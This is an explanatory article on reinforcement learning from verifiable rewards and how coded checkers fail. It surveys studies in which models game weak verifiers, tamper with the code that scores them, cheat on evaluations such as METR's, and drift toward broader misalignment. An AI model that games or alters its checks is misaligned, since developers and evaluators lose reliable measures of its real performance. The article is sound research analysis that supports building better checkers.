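Eight attempts at each of about 100 keywords produced 418 families that survived the filters. A language model reviewed the code and the wording of the questions. The researchers also removed families in which higher difficulty did not lower Claude's success rate. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems.

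| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

With three worked examples in the prompt, the starting model scored 70.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, so examples alone would have produced about half of that gain. On the harder version, always giving the most common answer to each task would have scored 13.1%. The researchers had also drawn some keywords from BIG-Bench Hard problems, so the benchmark was not entirely new.

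He and colleagues also tested whether variety matters, keeping the number of training problems near 16,000. The model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with 400 families, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. The largest collection did best, but more variety did not always help, since the model scored higher with 25 families than with 100.

Training worked better when Claude wrote checkers than when it wrote answer keys. When Claude produced the answers by reasoning in text, the model rewarded for matching them scored only 68.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. An error in the key makes the reward wrong, even though code does the matching. When Claude instead wrote code to compute the answers, the score was 74.9%, almost as high as with checkers.

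### Where the coded reward ends

ReSyn used Claude only before training. During training, code alone scored each attempt, so the reward was programmatic. For tasks without a checker, developers can have a language model grade responses against a rubric, in which case the reward is at most partly programmatic.

Suppose a rubric gives three points for a correct definition, one for an example and one for staying under 150 words. A 120-word response with a correct definition and no example scores 4 out of 5. Code can check the length, but a language model has to judge the definition and the example. A rubric therefore narrows the grader's task but still relies on learned judgement.

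Model graders can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The Tülu 3 team evaluated open-ended responses using a language model as judge for nine kinds of task and text similarity for two. The evaluation agreed with the majority of human raters 69.4% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 67% of the time. For seven of the nine kinds, the judge did better when it could see a human-written reference response. These figures come from a fixed set of responses, though, and agreement may fall once a policy trains on the judge's scores.

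When a program can check answers, adding a learned score may not help. When the Tülu 3 team added a reward model's score to the coded reward for GSM8K, the results were noisier and performance on that test was worse. But a general assistant also has to do tasks that no program can score, and Lambert notes that models trained with a large amount of RLVR are still trained with a great deal of RLHF.

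## Passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Some accounts of RLVR conclude that a policy cannot hack a coded reward, because such a reward contains no learned model to fool. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". The online course notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* describe the reward as "an objective signal that cannot be gamed". In *Lecture 5*, Lambert makes the milder claim that mathematics and code avoid the reward hacking problems of RLHF.

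A reward can fail even when the program that computes it has no bugs. Compilers and proof kernels are hard to exploit, but the model in Tan's Dafny experiments earned full reward without exploiting them. It returned 0, which the specification allowed.

### Three gaps between the check and the task

Suppose a developer wants a summary of a letter in at most 50 words, and rewards any response that a word counter accepts. The counter splits the text at spaces. The reward can then go wrong in three ways:

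- **Wrong acceptance.** A 55-word summary passes because slashes join ten of its words into five pairs, and the counter finds only 50 words.
- **Wrong rejection.** A 49-word summary fails because it contains two dashes with spaces around them, and the counter treats each dash as a word.
- **Wrong target.** Fifty words of nonsense pass. The counter worked correctly, but the developer wanted a summary.

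*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of checker errors, describes wrong acceptance and wrong rejection with two rates. Let $r^*$ be 1 if a response is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward it receives. If the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- .$$

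With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, a wrong response earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8. The difference, $J$, is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant $\rho^+$ drops out and $J$ determines how strongly training favours correct responses.

Neither rate measures whether the target is wrong, because $r^*$ itself then represents the wrong goal. The boundary between a wrong target and a wrong acceptance depends on how the developer states the task. Accepting a right answer with wrong reasoning is correct if the task was to find the answer, but is a wrong acceptance if the task was to give a valid argument.

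Rule-based matchers usually err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong work.

### Why Go hardly shows these gaps

AlphaZero's developers wanted a program that wins, and the rules of the game define winning, so a strange move that leads to a win is still a good move. The developers made few choices in coding the rules, so the reward could differ little from the task. The program also couldn't tamper with the scoring, because it could only choose legal moves, and no sequence of moves changes the code that scores the board.

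A video game's score can be equally precise and still measure the task poorly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

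The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The game counted the points correctly, so the error was in the choice of objective rather than in the checker.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward equals $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the change in some score $\Phi$ for the agent's situation. These changes add up to zero around a closed loop, so if $\Phi$ were the distance completed along the course, a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing. The game instead gave points for hitting targets, so the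 boat earned points for three more hits on every lap.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average of one while lowering the average of the other. It proves that when every probabilistic policy is available, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Suppose one policy does the task half the time and fails the check otherwise, so it averages 0.5 on both. Another does the task 40% of the time, passes by a shortcut 40% of the time, and fails on the rest, so it averages 0.8 on the check and 0.4 on the task. The theorem guarantees that such pairs of policies exist, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse.

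### Which errors a policy learns to use

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how checker errors affect RLVR. In one, RLVR tolerates the errors and any gaming comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies gaming. The evidence supports each account for a different kind of error.

Random errors in the rewards can do little harm. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that errors mostly slow training as long as $J$ is positive, although wrong acceptances often do more damage than wrong rejections at the same $J$. If $J$ is zero or negative, more training cannot help.

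Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a policy can learn the pattern. In another experiment, on arithmetic, researchers made a checker accept any response containing a particular word. The model trained with this checker answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained with a checker that had no such flaw. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Once a model can solve most of the problems, solving them earns more than a shortcut with an average reward of 0.5.

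A policy can also adapt to wrong rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a task in which wrong acceptances are easy to see. The answer has 12 digits, each 1 or 2, but the checker tests only the last two. A random answer has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being right and a 1 in 4 chance of passing. A policy that always gets the last two digits right earns full reward, so the reward does not favor getting the other ten right.

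In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak checker tested the rule only on the trains in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. The strict checker first renamed the trains and cars, so a list of names failed but a real rule still worked.

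They trained two copies of the same base model, one with each checker. With the weak checker, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening, while it stayed near zero with the strict checker. Existing models also took the shortcut. GPT-5-mini did so 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while the GPT-4 family never did. Those models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the training experiment is the better evidence, although it covers only one kind of puzzle.

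In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found almost no harm from weak tests in ordinary programming. One group of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 250 tasks with about three tests each, and another on the same tasks with about 105 different tests each. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the group with more tests led by only 0.20 points on new tasks. About 48% of the suspect programs that the weak tests had rewarded were wrong. The base model already wrote the same wrong outputs, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps.

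The difference may be whether the same shortcut works on many problems. Listing the trains works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to use that shortcut on the next one. In the largest category of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single shortcut to learn. Zhang limits the result to small models and short training.

### Test-gaming and whether it spreads

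A model can pass a weak test with a faulty program without interfering with the test. Helff and colleagues cite two 2025 reports of more direct gaming, one by Baker and colleagues and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these reports, models trained with reinforcement learning tampered with the code that scored them instead of writing programs that worked.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied how models start gaming tests, or passing them without doing the task, in a small coding environment that measures real success separately from the reward. Two of eight models learned to game the tests without being given examples of gaming. In another experiment, researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained gaming. Two of these models began gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real success collapsed. Gaming usually started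 when real success had stopped improving or had begun to fall. It carried over to other programming benchmarks, including harder problems, though at lower rates there.

More seriously, gaming might spread beyond programming. Training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code, after which the models gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. That experiment used imitation, with no programmatic reward.

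In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models in coding environments from Anthropic's production work and also fine-tuned them on synthetic documents. Models that learned to game the coding rewards showed strong and consistent misalignment in other settings.

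A follow-up, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, did not find the same spread. Its model learned to game rewards in some contexts and could sometimes find new ways to do so in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The result may differ because the follow-up used reinforcement learning alone. Another possible explanation, raised by Zhang, is that the spread depends on the model doing something recognisable as cheating, rather than writing an ordinary bug that slips past weak tests. Zhang's experiment did not test this. It is still unclear when gaming a coded reward leads to wider misbehaviour.

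### Test scores depend on the checker too

Developers use coded checks both to train models and to evaluate finished ones. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, with each model's fixes graded by hidden tests. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, recommended in February 2026 that developers stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had flawed tests or descriptions. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

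The tests' main fault was rejecting correct fixes. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently, so the 59.4% share of flawed problems doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

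The benchmark also rewarded memorization. Models had seen some of the problems and fixes in training, which helped them pass tests that required details missing from the description. For instance, GPT-5.2 recalled an unstated detail from the software's release notes. Tests can also accept wrong solutions. *Checking the Checkers* cites a separate audit in which an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled problems, a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed.

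METR (2026) found in June that an evaluation's result could depend almost entirely on how evaluators treat cheating. METR was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

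| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The audit and the time horizon show that capable models and experienced developers still encounter checkers that fail. Both concern evaluation, so they don't show what a model would learn from training on either set of tests.

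### Repairable checkers and over-optimised reward models

Coded checkers have an advantage, however, because people can read, test and fix them. Renaming the trains removed the shortcut that Helff and colleagues had found. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests checkers automatically for defects before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and this small audit predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code. In a study of agents that use software tools, hardening the graders cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. Such repairs close the loopholes that people have found, but they don't guarantee that there are no others.

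Learned rewards are harder to repair and have also been over-optimised, with the score rising while the quality of the work fell. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained with a process reward model's score as its reward. In another experiment, a language-model judge that accepted stock opening phrases provided the reward, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as one such phrase. Another group compared a rule-based checker with a fine-tuned judge and found that the rule limited how far the policy improved, but only the judge's reward diverged from the true result.

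Lambert's milder claim therefore holds up better than the claim that a coded reward cannot be gamed. When answer matchers in mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject correct work, and a policy gains much less from that error than from having wrong work accepted. *Checking the Checkers* likewise calls it sound to choose rule-based rewards for their resistance to hacking.

Avoiding learned rewards altogether is harder outside mathematics and code. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how, for requests with checkable constraints, developers have added learned reward models or language-model judges to assess whether a response also fulfils the rest of the request. This addresses the mismatch between the check and the task, but it reintroduces a learned reward that the policy may learn to exploit.

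### A checker within the learner's reach

Programs were gaming coded rewards before RLVR. The CoastRunners agent did so in 2016, and in 2022 a theorem prover exploited rounding errors to "prove" that 2 = 3. Each exploited flaws in a single game or proof environment. The CoastRunners agent had to find the lagoon by trial and error, but a language model starts with general knowledge of software and tests from pretraining, so it may produce a shortcut early enough for the reward to reinforce it.

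A coding agent also acts on files and programs, which may include the tests that determine its reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could alter its own evaluator. Its early attempts to do so failed and it returned to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, it gamed the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. This pattern appeared most readily when the model could earn little reward by solving problems properly.

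The survey found no training studies of checker errors in long agentic tasks, so it is unclear how often larger models would behave this way in such tasks. Developers can restore the separation between player and referee that Go has by design if they keep the checker outside the agent's environment. The agent could still write a wrong program that passes the tests, because a test suite measures only what its authors thought to test.
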